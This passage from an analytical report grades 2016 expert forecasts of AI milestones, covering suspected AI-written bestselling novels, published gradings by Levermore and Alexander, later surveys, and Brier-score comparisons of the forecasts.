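Books with more than 25% AI text made up a tenth of the best-selling 5%, or about 77 novels. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies for $643,000. Sales on that scale could put a book on the *Times* list if enough came in one week. But the e-book editions of many self-published novels would be ineligible, because Amazon's subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, requires authors to sell the e-book only through Amazon, and the *Times* doesn't count such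 titles.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, among top-selling books, those with more than 25% AI text also borrowed more rare expressions from other books than those with no AI text. They counted an expression as rare if it appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. The overlap rose with revenue, so part of the AI books' appeal may come from other novelists' distinctive phrases.

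The main weakness of this evidence is that a person could have written up to three-quarters of any of these novels. Many probably contain much more AI text than the 25% threshold requires. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that researchers found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. A detector also cannot show who thought of the plot, or how many drafts someone threw away.

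### Known and suspected AI fiction

The table lists the best-known cases, some of which rest on allegations that the author denies.

| Work | What happened | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| *Death of an Author*, Stephen Marche (2023) | Published as a short novel | Plot, prompts and selection; about 5% of the words |
| Coral Hart's romances (since 2025) | 370 novels under 21 pen names | Direction and publishing; share of the text not stated |
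| *Shy Girl*, Mia Ballard (2026) | Withdrawn in Britain, cancelled in the US | Disputed |
| Prize-winning story linked to *Granta* (2026) | Won the prize, then came under suspicion | Unknown |
| *Daggermouth*, H. M. Wolfe (2026) | No. 1 on the *Publishers Weekly* hardcover fiction list | All of it, according to the author |
| Novel by Thélyson Orélien (2026) | German edition cancelled | Unknown |
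| *Wild Horse Country*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens (2026) | Reportedly dropped by the author's agent | All of it, according to the author |

Marche's book began as a publisher's proposal for a novel of about 25,000 words, 95% of it computer-generated, according to The Atlantic's *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (2023). The book attracted attention as an experiment but was not a bestseller.

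Hart's success depends on volume. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* interview in which Hart reported earning "high six figures" from the 370 novels. An earlier report put Hart's sales at about 50,000 copies from more than 200 books, an average of at most about 250 copies each. However, Kindle Unlimited pays authors by the number of pages people read, so Hart would earn little from books that readers soon abandoned.

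*Shy Girl*, a horror novel, got further into traditional publishing. Pangram's founder tested it and found that 78% of the text appeared to be AI-generated, according to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*. Ballard, the author, said that an acquaintance hired to edit the self-published version had used AI. Hachette, which had already published the book in Britain, stopped printing it there and dropped its plans for an American edition.

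*Daggermouth* is the most commercially successful of these books. Wolfe first published it as a Kindle e-book. In February 2026 Simon & Schuster paid seven figures for it and a sequel, according to an article from *The Atlantic* that Annabaa published in translation as *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*. The book had also spent months on *USA Today*'s best-seller list. The article reported that the researchers behind the Amazon study had flagged it as partly AI-generated.

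ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) reports that the detector's score was 60%, that Wolfe denies using AI and that *The Atlantic* acknowledged there was no definitive proof. Mohit Iyyer, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the magazine that an entirely human book was extremely unlikely to score so high. Detectors check a long book piece by piece, so a false score of 60% would take many separate mistakes. But those mistakes might not be independent, because a detector could repeat the same error throughout the book if the writer's style resembles a chatbot's.

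The short story is relevant because the milestone covers short stories as well as novels. Bransford (2026), a writer and editing consultant, described it as the work of a self-professed AI enthusiast, with all the hallmarks of AI writing. Style is weak evidence that a model wrote the story, but if one did, AI can already impress literary judges.

Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of Orélien's novel in November 2026, citing undisclosed use of AI. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Mertens denies using AI to write *Wild Horse Country* and says that drafts, research and handwritten notes show who wrote it.

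No author is known to have reached the *Times* list with a novel that they admit AI mostly wrote. *Daggermouth* may well have made the list, since a hardcover that tops the *Publishers Weekly* list would normally appear on the *Times* list too. But it would count towards the milestone only if the detector is right and Wolfe is wrong.

### Could an AI novel have been on the list unnoticed?

Authors have good reasons to hide their use of AI. Hart advises them not to disclose it unless legally required, because those who disclose it receive insults and death threats. They can also lose contracts. Publishers worry too, because American copyright law protects only human writing, so rivals could be free to copy an AI-written book.

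Hidden AI use is hard to measure. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contained AI text, but warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text. Readers who defended Wolfe argued that the only sure proof is a confession or a prompt left in the book by mistake. In 2025, readers of a fantasy novel found such a prompt, which asked a chatbot to imitate another author.

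The milestone is partly unobservable, since an AI novel might already have reached the list without anyone knowing. Someone who fine-tuned a model on a popular author's work could probably get its prose past a detector, and publishers have long concealed who writes some of their books. Hart knows of authors who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters.

But widespread use would be hard to hide. The best detectors catch nearly all unedited AI text, and anyone can buy the bestsellers and test them. If unedited chatbot novels regularly became bestsellers, people would probably have noticed. Secrecy also matters less for the generous reading, because a lab could test it openly by giving readers whole novels without saying who wrote them.

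For the demanding reading, it is as hard to check how much of a book humans wrote as it is for a song. People can hide their use of AI, which makes it less certain that AI has failed this reading but does not justify assuming that it has succeeded. The lack of an openly AI-written bestseller is also only weak evidence that the task is too hard for AI, because publishers and authors have so much to lose by trying.

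### Has AI met the Novel milestone?

On the generous reading, AI met the milestone in July 2026, when the Amazon study showed that novels with large amounts of AI text were among the bestsellers in their genres. These books were on sale before the ten-year mark. The 2025 experiment had already shown that ordinary readers often prefer AI prose to trained writers' prose. By choosing the best of many drafts, a leading lab could also very probably produce a short story as good as many in bestselling collections, which do not have to satisfy critics.

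This is the weakest of the generous verdicts. Nobody knows how much of the successful novels was written by people, and the blind test that favoured AI only used texts of up to 450 words. The verdict does not depend on *Daggermouth*, but a confirmed case of that kind would make the verdict much stronger. If the verdict is right, the aggregate forecast was 23 years too late, the largest error for any of the 13 milestones.

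The milestone is unmet on the demanding reading, which requires a system to routinely plan and write *New York Times* bestsellers without human help. No system is known to have done this even once.

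## How have others graded these forecasts, and why did they disagree?

Two people graded all 32 milestones in 2023, and both thought the 2016 forecasts had held up well. Levermore (2023) judged that the experts "did a fairly good job". The blogger Scott Alexander concluded that the forecasts were "just right" in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*. On the 13 milestones about language, music and writing, their published grades differ only over the school essay. But they reached that agreement partly by arguing with each other online, often with little evidence.

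### Levermore's rule

Levermore looked for tasks that AI labs had publicly shown AI could do by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because a lab may need a year to build a system, Levermore compared these results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. This comparison was only possible for the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date in the fixed-years framing was 2026.

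By this rule, AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones. Levermore considered anything from 7 to 15 plausible and estimated by eye that the experts had expected about 9. A more exact method is to draw straight lines between the three dates in each forecast and read off the probability at five and a half years. These probabilities add up to 9.2, so Levermore's estimate was sound.

A total can be nearly correct because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The straight-line probabilities support this. They add up to an expected 3.3 of the seven game-playing milestones, but AI had met only one, poker. For the 13 milestones about language, music and writing, they add up to an expected 2.9, and AI had met four.

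### How the rulings become a score

Levermore summed up the result as a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Levermore gave each milestone a single probability, the one attached to the latest forecast date that had already passed. For Essay, the median answers gave a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven. Levermore therefore counted the forecast for five and a half years as 10%, although a straight line between those two points would give 38%. Milestones whose 10% date had not yet arrived also counted as 10%. The table reconstructs the calculation.

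| Forecast | Outcome | Milestones | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unmet | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Met | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50% | Met or unmet | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | Met | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. Most of the penalty comes from the six milestones in the second row, which include Transcribe, Open quest and Unkn quest.

Levermore warned that rounding down was unfair to the experts. It hurt their score on tasks that AI had already managed but helped it on tasks that AI had not. Using straight-line interpolation instead of rounding gives a score of 0.22, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

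Levermore also found that the experts would have done worse if they had all been more optimistic or more pessimistic. Rounding matters more for this finding. The table shows the scores after moving every forecast by the same factor, first as Levermore reported them and then with straight lines.

| Forecast dates | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as far away | 0.26 or 0.27 (copies of the post differ) | 0.23 |
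| 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times as close | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times as close | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Small shifts in the forecast dates make a big difference under Levermore's method because they can push a date past the cut-off. For example, Factoid's even chance came at five years, and moving it to six cuts the forecast from 50% to 10%. With straight-line interpolation, only the most optimistic version does clearly worse, so the early 2023 results are weak evidence about whether the experts had the overall pace right.

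Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But this was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Giving every milestone a 30% chance would have scored about 0.21, the same as the experts.

### A revision that rested on a game of Scrabble

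Levermore first published a score of 0.19 and raised it to 0.21 within days, after Alexander questioned some of the rulings in the comments. Levermore changed the StarCraft milestone from met to unmet, because the best program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best. The Explain milestone, which requires a machine to explain its moves in any computer game it plays well, went from unmet to met, so the number of milestones met stayed at 10.

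Only one of these changes affected the score. When a grader switches a milestone from unmet to met, the score of N forecasts rises by:

(1 − 2p) / N

StarCraft's forecast counted as 50%, so changing its ruling does not affect the score. Explain's forecast was 10%, so changing its ruling moves the score by 0.8 / 32, or 0.025, which accounts for the whole revision.

The evidence for Explain was weak. Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well, and then asked it to imagine watching another program play an Atari game and describe the play. Neither exercise shows that a machine can explain the choices of a system that plays a game at a high level. The ruling based on them moved the headline figure by more than a tenth.

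### Alexander's grading

Alexander used a simpler method, comparing the year AI first met each milestone with the year by which the median expert had given it an even chance of being met. The article mentions three judges but does not name them or explain how they decided. The judges credited ChatGPT with meeting five milestones, including all three about answering questions.

Alexander counted six milestones for which the experts' dates were too early and six for which they were too late, which suggests no bias in either direction. The dates in the article's own table make seven or eight of the forecasts too early, depending on how one treats a gap of half a year, but this miscount hardly affects the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that about half of the milestones had not yet been met and had forecast dates in 2023 or later, so the balance could still have shifted in either direction.

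Alexander also noted that only one event the experts had been 90% sure of failed to happen on time, which was AI beating people at Angry Birds. But Alexander qualified the praise, having found that experts who answered the same questions in 2022 did far worse.

The table sets both gradings beside the dates on the generous reading.

| Milestone | Levermore (to February 2023) | Alexander (2023) | Generous reading |
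|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Subtitles | Unmet | Unmet | March 2017 |
| Translate | Unmet | Unmet | July 2024 |
| Phone bank | Unmet | Unmet | August 2025 |
| Transcribe | Met | 2022 | December 2022 |
| Read aloud | Unmet | Unmet | 2025 |
| Factoid | Met | 2022 | September 2025 |
| Open quest | Met | 2022 | April 2026 |
| Unkn quest | Met | 2022 | December 2021 |
| Essay | Unmet | 2023 | April 2023 |
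| Top forty | Unmet | Unmet | August 2026 |
| Taylor | Unmet | Unmet | November 2025 |
| Novel | Unmet | Unmet | July 2026 |

The two graders were more lenient about Factoid and Open quest than the survey's wording allows. In late 2022, ChatGPT answered from memory instead of searching the internet, and no well-known test had compared it with experts.

The near-total agreement between the two columns is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's post, then publicly discussed the disputed rulings with Levermore and accepted all of Levermore's answers. Two independent graders might have disagreed on three or four of the 13.

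### Transcribe: a typical person or a professional?

Alexander had planned to mark the Transcribe milestone as unmet because he thought AI was not close to the best human transcribers. Levermore replied that the milestone only requires a machine to match a typical person, and that Whisper had come close to professionals. Alexander had misremembered the question and conceded the point.

That settled the human standard but not the conditions. Another commenter tried Whisper on a recorded talk and was impressed that it got "Hyderabad" right where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and". But on a noisy recording with a variety of accents, Whisper seemed to do worse than a typical person would, and the commenter would have judged it just short of the milestone. The generous and demanding readings of Transcribe still differ over this kind of recording.

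### Translate: quick tests against friends' opinions

Alexander counted Translate as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore ruled it unmet, but called the supporting evidence "questionable anecdata". Three of Levermore's bilingual friends, one of whom had taken a university module in translation, thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. Levermore also knew of an organisation that still paid untrained bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese, and noted that the French newspaper *Le Monde* had journalists edit the machine-assisted translations for its English edition.

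None of this evidence directly tests translation. The friends were judging their own work, and Levermore acknowledged that an employer may keep its translators out of habit. Editing at a national newspaper also suggests a professional standard, higher than the milestone's. By contrast, a commenter who speaks Italian and English found that AI usually translated better than they did, except with idioms.

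Alexander accepted Levermore's ruling but remained less sure of it than of any other. In hindsight, it was a close call. The best public systems of February 2023 were somewhat weaker than GPT-4, which was released a few weeks later and made about as many errors as junior professionals in the 2024 comparison.

### Essay: 5 out of 9 for the whaling question

Levermore judged Essay unmet because no report had turned up of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT earning high marks at school, and argued that someone would surely have talked about it by then. But ChatGPT was only three months old, and pupils who got high marks with it had good reason not to say so. Levermore also had some direct evidence, including two ChatGPT history essays that a high-school teacher had given 9 out of 20 or less.

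Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* were surprised by the ruling. One cited a *New York Times* report about Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor in Michigan, who had read "the best paper in the class" and then learned that the student who submitted it had used ChatGPT. Levermore replied that the student might have written part of the paper.

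Another commenter asked ChatGPT for a 1,200-word essay on the survey's sample question about whaling and the industrial revolution. A friend who taught history praised the essay's grammar and structure but wanted more critical analysis and historical detail, and gave it 5 out of 9, "maybe a 6". That is a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16, but not a high grade.

The mark supports Levermore's ruling but came after it, so it was not the reason for it. It is one mark for one essay, from a teacher who admitted knowing nothing about whaling. The essay was under 500 words, less than half of what the commenter had asked for, and it never mentioned coal. A more persistent user could probably have got a better essay.

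By spring 2023, better models had settled Levermore and Alexander's disagreement about the quality of AI essays, and the two disagreed only about which date to use. After seeing essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, Levermore agreed that the essays were good enough but did not change the published ruling because of the February cut-off. Levermore conceded that OpenAI must have built the model before then, which is a good argument for counting Essay as met under the survey's definition of feasible.

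Counting Essay as met raises the number of milestones met from 10 to 11 and the score from 0.21 to 0.24, close to the 0.25 that forecasting 50% for every milestone would get. Nearly all of the score's increase comes from rounding the forecast down to 10%. With the straight-line value of 38%, the change would add less than 0.01.

One ruling has even more influence on a smaller set of forecasts. Applying Levermore's method to the 13 milestones alone also gives a score of 0.21, but the score rises to 0.27 if Essay counts as met. A single teacher's mark could therefore decide whether the experts seem better or worse than someone with no opinion.

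### Gradings since 2023

Levermore hoped to update the grading a year later and set up a public spreadsheet to track the milestones. Its column for January 2024 lists 11 milestones as met (the original ten plus Essay), and the other 21 entries are blank. Nobody appears to have published a complete regrading since then.

The survey's organisers have not provided one either, not even when Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats Essay and Factoid as achieved by ChatGPT and GPT-4, but it relies on an article from 2023. Newer gradings deal with other forecasts, such as those by 421 people in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

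### Was the Essay forecast exactly right?

Alexander's favourite example of the experts' foresight was the school essay. The article gives 2023 as both the forecast year and the year it happened, calls the forecast "exactly right" and describes the accuracy as "mind-boggling". But the survey produced three different dates for an even chance of success:

- 2023, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing
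- 2026, the aggregate forecast
- 2036, the date by which the median answer in the fixed-years framing reached 50%

Alexander used only the first. The respondents who supplied probabilities gave the essay a 25% chance by 2026, so they would have been surprised to see it in 2023. Later in the article, Alexander criticises the survey for this kind of inconsistency, using image classification as the example, but does not return to the essay.

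The article also credits the forecast to "this panel of 352 experts", but according to Grace and colleagues, only 42 people saw the Essay question, and the 2023 date probably comes from about half of them. The respondents gave AI a 10% chance of writing history essays by 2018, a 50% chance by 2023 and a 90% chance by 2031, so Alexander overstated their forecast when he wrote that AI would "probably" be doing so by 2023.

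The match also depends on what counts as success. The task may have been feasible a year before GPT-4 came out, which would make the 2023 forecast about a year too late, though still very good. The aggregate forecast would be about four years too late and the fixed-years forecast about 14. If the essay also has to get past today's AI-writing detectors, AI has still not met the milestone, and only the 2036 forecast could still be right.

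## Did the 2016 respondents foresee this, or were they lucky?

A forecast can come true by luck. One way to check for this is to ask similar people the same question later, because anyone who understands how a field is progressing should forecast an event better as it gets closer. Several surveys have since repeated the 2016 questions.

### Later surveys with the same questions

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports the answers 296 researchers gave in late 2019 and early 2020. Respondents predicted when seven of the 13 milestones would be achieved, which is a stricter standard than being feasible. The wording stayed the same for Phone bank, Transcribe and Read aloud, but the school essay became a ten-page essay for a college class.

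AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all of the original questions and received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August 2022. A third edition in October 2023 received 2,778 responses. AI Impacts ran a fourth in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

The table covers only the fixed-probabilities framing. Each date is the survey year plus the median number of years until an even chance. The 2022 dates come from Alexander.

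| Milestone | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | Fall in years to wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta | 2036 | – | 2032 | 2.5 |
| Subtitles | 2026 | – | 2028 | 2.7 |
| Translate | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 | 2.7 |
| Phone bank | 2022 | 2027 | 2027 | 1.2 |
| Transcribe | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 | 2.7 |
| Read aloud | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 | 1.9 |
| Factoid | 2021 | – | 2026.5 | 1.6 |
| Open quest | 2026 | – | 2027 | 2.3 |
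| Unkn quest | 2026 | – | 2032 | 5.0 |
| Essay | 2023 | 2029 | 2025 | 1.2 |
| Top forty | 2026 | 2024.5 | 2029 | 2.6 |
| Taylor | 2026 | – | 2027 | 2.4 |
| Novel | 2046 | 2034 | 2032 | 6.1 |

The last column comes from a statistical comparison by Grace and colleagues and appears to show how many fewer years the average respondent gave in 2023 than in 2022, with extreme answers left out. If so, about 1.2 years of each fall is the time that passed between the two surveys. The paper plots the 2023 aggregate forecasts on a chart instead of listing them, but none of the 13 is among the tasks it names as more than ten years away, so the forecasts gave all 13 at least an even chance by 2033. For Taylor, the even-chance date was 2028 at the latest.

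### Why the bestseller has two dates for 2016

The aggregate forecasts are harder to compare. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2059 as the 2016 survey's date for AI to write a bestselling novel, while Grace and colleagues gave 2049. The dates differ because the two papers combined the same 27 people's answers in different ways.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The later paper also fitted gamma curves, but it took the median shape and the median scale, the two numbers that define a gamma curve, and drew a single curve from them.

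The second method can give odd results. A curve's average wait is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose three people's curves have shapes of 1, 5 and 3 and scales of 10, 2 and 8, so their average waits are 10, 10 and 24 years. The median shape is 3 and the median scale is 8, so the combined curve has an average wait of 24 years, although two of the three people expected 10.

| Milestone | 2016, averaged curves | 2019, averaged curves | 2016, median shape and scale | 2019, median shape and scale |
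|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 2024.4 | 2025.8 | 2024.4 | 2025.5 |
| Phone bank | 2024.7 | 2026.2 | 2022.4 | 2025.9 |
| Transcribe | 2024.3 | 2025.0 | 2026.6 | 2024.9 |
| Read aloud | 2025.4 | 2023.2 | 2025.8 | 2024.8 |
| Essay | 2026.0 | 2026.3 | 2025.3 | 2026.9 |
| Top forty | 2027.9 | 2028.0 | 2038.9 | 2031.2 |
| Novel | 2049.5 | 2034.8 | 2058.8 | 2034.1 |

The choice of method matters even more for the hit song. The later paper reported that researchers had become more optimistic about it, and by the paper's own method the forecast date moved nearly eight years closer, but with averaged curves it did not move. The forecast date for the bestseller moved closer by both methods, by 25 years with one and 15 with the other.

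The paper uses medians because earlier research had found them more accurate and less sensitive to extreme answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of a similar change to its own surveys' combined forecasts as high, but its confidence that the change would be an improvement as very low.

### Alexander's case for luck

Alexander admired the 2016 forecasts until he compared them with those from 2022. Some of the 2022 answers gave future dates for tasks AI had already done. For example, a program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

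ChatGPT came out less than four months after the 2022 survey closed. Alexander's judges thought it met five milestones, which the survey's median forecasts had put between four and ten years away. Those forecasts included 4.5 years for answering easily Googleable factual questions, five for open-ended factual questions, and ten for factual questions with no definite correct answer.

Alexander's explanation draws on Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Respondents with no real idea may choose a number that sounds right for a hard but not impossible task, such as six years. That answer meant 2022 to people surveyed in 2016 and 2028 to people surveyed in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents look prescient and the 2022 respondents look foolish, although both gave the same answer.

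Alexander reasoned that the forecast dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022 if everyone gave such stock answers, and would not have moved if opinions about the dates had stayed the same. Across all 32 milestones the median shift was three years, which he took to be halfway between the two.

### How far should the dates have moved?

Even forecasters who never give stock answers must choose a later date if they gave a task an even chance of being done by 2021 and believe in 2022 that it still can't be done.

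The size of this shift can be calculated. Let F(t) be the probability, as judged in 2016, that a task will be feasible within t years. If six years pass without success, the new date for an even chance is the time t at which:

F(t) = (1 + F(6)) / 2

For Translate, the median answers in 2016 were a 10% chance within three years, 50% within seven and 90% within 15. Straight lines between these points give a 40% chance within six years, by 2022. If the milestone had not been reached by then, the new median date is when the curve reaches 70%, halfway between 40% and 100%. That is 11 years after the survey, in 2027, which was also the median answer in 2022.

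The table shows the same calculation for all 13 milestones. The stock-answer column shows the result if respondents gave the same number of years in 2022 as in 2016.

| Milestone | If respondents gave stock answers | If the 2016 opinion had not changed | Actual 2022 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta | 2042 | 2038 | 2032 |
| Subtitles | 2032 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Translate | 2029 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Phone bank | 2028 | 2024.5 | 2027 |
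| Transcribe | 2032 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Read aloud | 2032 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Factoid | 2027 | 2024.5 | 2026.5 |
| Open quest | 2032 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Unkn quest | 2032 | 2028 | 2032 |
| Essay | 2029 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Top forty | 2032 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Taylor | 2032 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Novel | 2052 | 2047.5 | 2032 |

Assuming that respondents' opinions hadn't changed predicts the 2022 answers better than assuming they gave stock answers for ten of the 13 tasks. The exceptions are Phone bank, Factoid and Unkn quest. The first assumption typically misses by about a year, compared with four years for the second. The shift in dates is therefore poor evidence that most respondents were giving stock answers.

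The 2022 forecasts suggest that researchers reacted too little to the transformer and GPT-3. Both had appeared by that summer and should have brought many of these dates closer. Only Novel and Rosetta moved much closer than they would have if opinion had not changed, and Essay moved a little. However, progress on the survey's tasks as a whole had looked slow. *Forecasting AI Progress* calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be achieved by January 2022, and counted only two, both in games.

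The calculation treats the median answers of a changing group as one person's opinion. The answers are also coarse, since the 2022 median was exactly five or ten years for nine of the 13 milestones. A group that says "ten years" in 2016 and "five years" in 2022 will look consistent even if both numbers are guesses.

### When the same people answered twice

The 2019 team also asked some of the 2016 respondents about the same milestones. Five people who forecast Transcribe and six who forecast Read aloud gave a median of ten years in 2016 and seven in 2019, so the predicted date stayed at 2026, as it would if their opinions hadn't changed. But the median for the nine people who forecast Translate rose from five years to ten, which moved the date from 2021 to 2029. The groups were tiny, and the 2019 question described a harder test, which could explain some of the delay.

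The best evidence that respondents were improvising comes from the fixed-years framing. In 2016, respondents estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019, the periods were 1, 5 and 10 years, so ten years went from the shortest period to the longest. The median chance of success within ten years rose from 40% to 90% for Phone bank, and from 25% to 85% for Essay, even though the essay task was harder in 2019.

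Three years of progress cannot easily explain this, because in the fixed-probabilities framing the dates for both tasks moved later. Respondents seem to have spread their probabilities over whatever periods they were given.

### Confusing questions, strict readings and generous graders

The answers about finished tasks may reflect the wording of the questions more than the respondents' foresight. Asking when something will become feasible implies that it isn't feasible yet, so a respondent who knew about Pluribus might have assumed that the question meant something harder. Alexander anticipated this objection. The ChatGPT milestones matter to the argument because nobody had visibly met them when the survey was open, so asking when they would become feasible wasn't misleading.

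Respondents may also have read words such as "any" strictly. If so, they had good reason to think in 2022 that some tasks were years away.

Many of the later respondents worked on other things, such as computer vision or robots, and had no special knowledge of language models. That was also true in 2016, so it does not explain why the earlier group seemed to do better.

The most damaging reply to Alexander concerns whether ChatGPT met the question-answering milestones. On the generous reading, AI met "Factoid" in September 2025 and "Open quest" in April 2026, so the 2022 forecasts for those two were only about a year late. Of the three milestones, only "Unkn quest" still supports Alexander, because the 2022 respondents put it ten years away although WebGPT had arguably met it in December 2021.

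This does not fully excuse the 2022 group. AI has met 12 of the 13 milestones on the generous reading, and the 2022 dates were too late for all 12. They typically missed by about two and a half years, compared with about two for the 2016 dates, although the later group had six more years of evidence. On the demanding reading, AI has met only Translate, and most of the 2022 dates are still in the future.

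### What changed after ChatGPT

By October 2023, nearly all AI researchers must have known what chatbots could do. Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate forecasts had moved closer for 21 of the 32 tasks and further away for 11, and were one year closer on average. For all 13 language, music and writing milestones, respondents gave fewer years than in 2022, whereas purely stock answers would have stayed the same.

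For the essay task, the predicted wait fell by 1.2 years, about the time between the surveys, so the forecast date hardly moved. By the later survey, GPT-4 had been out for seven months, and the respondents had very likely seen essays by chatbots. They may have had a stricter standard in mind, or assumed from the question that no AI had yet done the task. Ignorance of the technology is a much less likely explanation.

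Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask", because individual answers vary widely and small changes in wording change the results a lot. But they also point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

The pattern across the 13 tasks suggests that the 2016 respondents had a roughly correct idea of the overall pace but little idea of which tasks would come first. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they answered "ten years" for seven milestones that, on the generous reading, AI met at various times between 2017 and 2026. The same answer for all seven was bound to be right for some of them, so the match between the 2023 forecast for Essay and the arrival of GPT-4 was probably mostly luck.

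## What score do the forecasts earn at the ten-year mark?

One good forecast, such as the 2023 date for the school essay, can be luck. Scoring all 13 forecasts together is a better test, and it became possible in mid-2026. If the two framings count equally, the forecasts scored about the same as giving every milestone a 50% chance. Scored separately, the two framings got very different results, and which one did better depended on whether the generous or the demanding reading was used.

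### Verdicts and forecasts side by side

The table sets the verdicts reached so far beside the median probability that respondents in each framing gave to success within ten years.

| Milestone | Generous reading | Demanding reading | Fixed-years forecast | Fixed-probabilities forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta | Unmet | Unmet | 20% | 10% |
| Subtitles | Met | Unmet | 30% | 50% |
| Translate | Met | Met | 50% | 65% |
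| Phone bank | Met | Unmet | 40% | 90% |
| Transcribe | Met | Unmet | 65% | 50% |
| Read aloud | Met | Unmet | 50% | 50% |
| Factoid | Met | Unmet | 50% | 90% |
| Open quest | Met | Unmet | 50% | 50% |
| Unkn quest | Met | Unmet | 40% | 50% |
| Essay | Met | Unmet | 25% | 65% |
| Top forty | Met | Unmet | 27.5% | 50% |
| Taylor | Met | Unmet | 60% | 50% |
| Novel | Met | Unmet | 1% | 10% |
| **Total** | **12 met** | **1 met** | **5.1 expected** | **6.8 expected** |

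The fixed-years column comes straight from the median answers AI Impacts published. In the other framing, one of the three median answers is exactly ten years for 11 of the 13 milestones, so the probability paired with that answer is the ten-year forecast. For the phone bank milestone, for example, that probability is 90%.

Translate and Essay fall between two answers. Both had a 50% chance at seven years and a 90% chance at 15, and a straight line between those points gives:

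50% + (10 − 7) / (15 − 7) × 40% = 65%

A smooth curve might give a slightly higher figure, but using 70% for both would change the scores below by less than 0.01.

Two of the generous verdicts, Novel and Top forty, rest on evidence from after the ten-year mark, but they count because the works had been released by that date.

The "unmet" verdicts stay provisional until late June 2027, when the year that the survey allows a lab runs out.

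### Expected and actual successes

Respondents in the fixed-years framing expected about five successes, and those in the fixed-probabilities framing expected about seven. Both groups were far too cautious on the generous reading, with 12 successes, and far too optimistic on the demanding reading, with only one.

In 2023 Levermore predicted that in another five years we would have "a good sense" of how the experts' 50% estimates had turned out. In the fixed-probabilities framing, seven milestones were forecast to have exactly a 50% chance of being met within ten years. If the forecasts were good, we would expect AI to have met three or four of them. AI met all seven on the generous reading and none on the demanding one.

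The aggregate forecast gives a similar result. It gave nine milestones at least an even chance of being met within ten years. AI met all nine and three of the other four on the generous reading, but it met only Translate on the demanding reading.

### The Brier scores

Essay shows how the Brier score's squared gaps work out for a single milestone:

- Fixed-years, generous reading: (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625
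- Fixed-years, demanding reading: (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625
- Fixed-probabilities, generous reading: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225
- Fixed-probabilities, demanding reading: (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225

Respondents who gave the essay a 25% chance therefore receive a penalty nine times as large on one reading as on the other. On the generous reading, the penalties for all 13 milestones add up to 4.60 in the fixed-years framing, and dividing by 13 gives a score of 0.35. The table shows the scores for each combination, calculated the same way. Lower scores are better.

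| Outcome | Fixed-years | Fixed-probabilities | Average of the two forecasts | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous reading (12 met) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Demanding reading (1 met) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| If AI had met all 13 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

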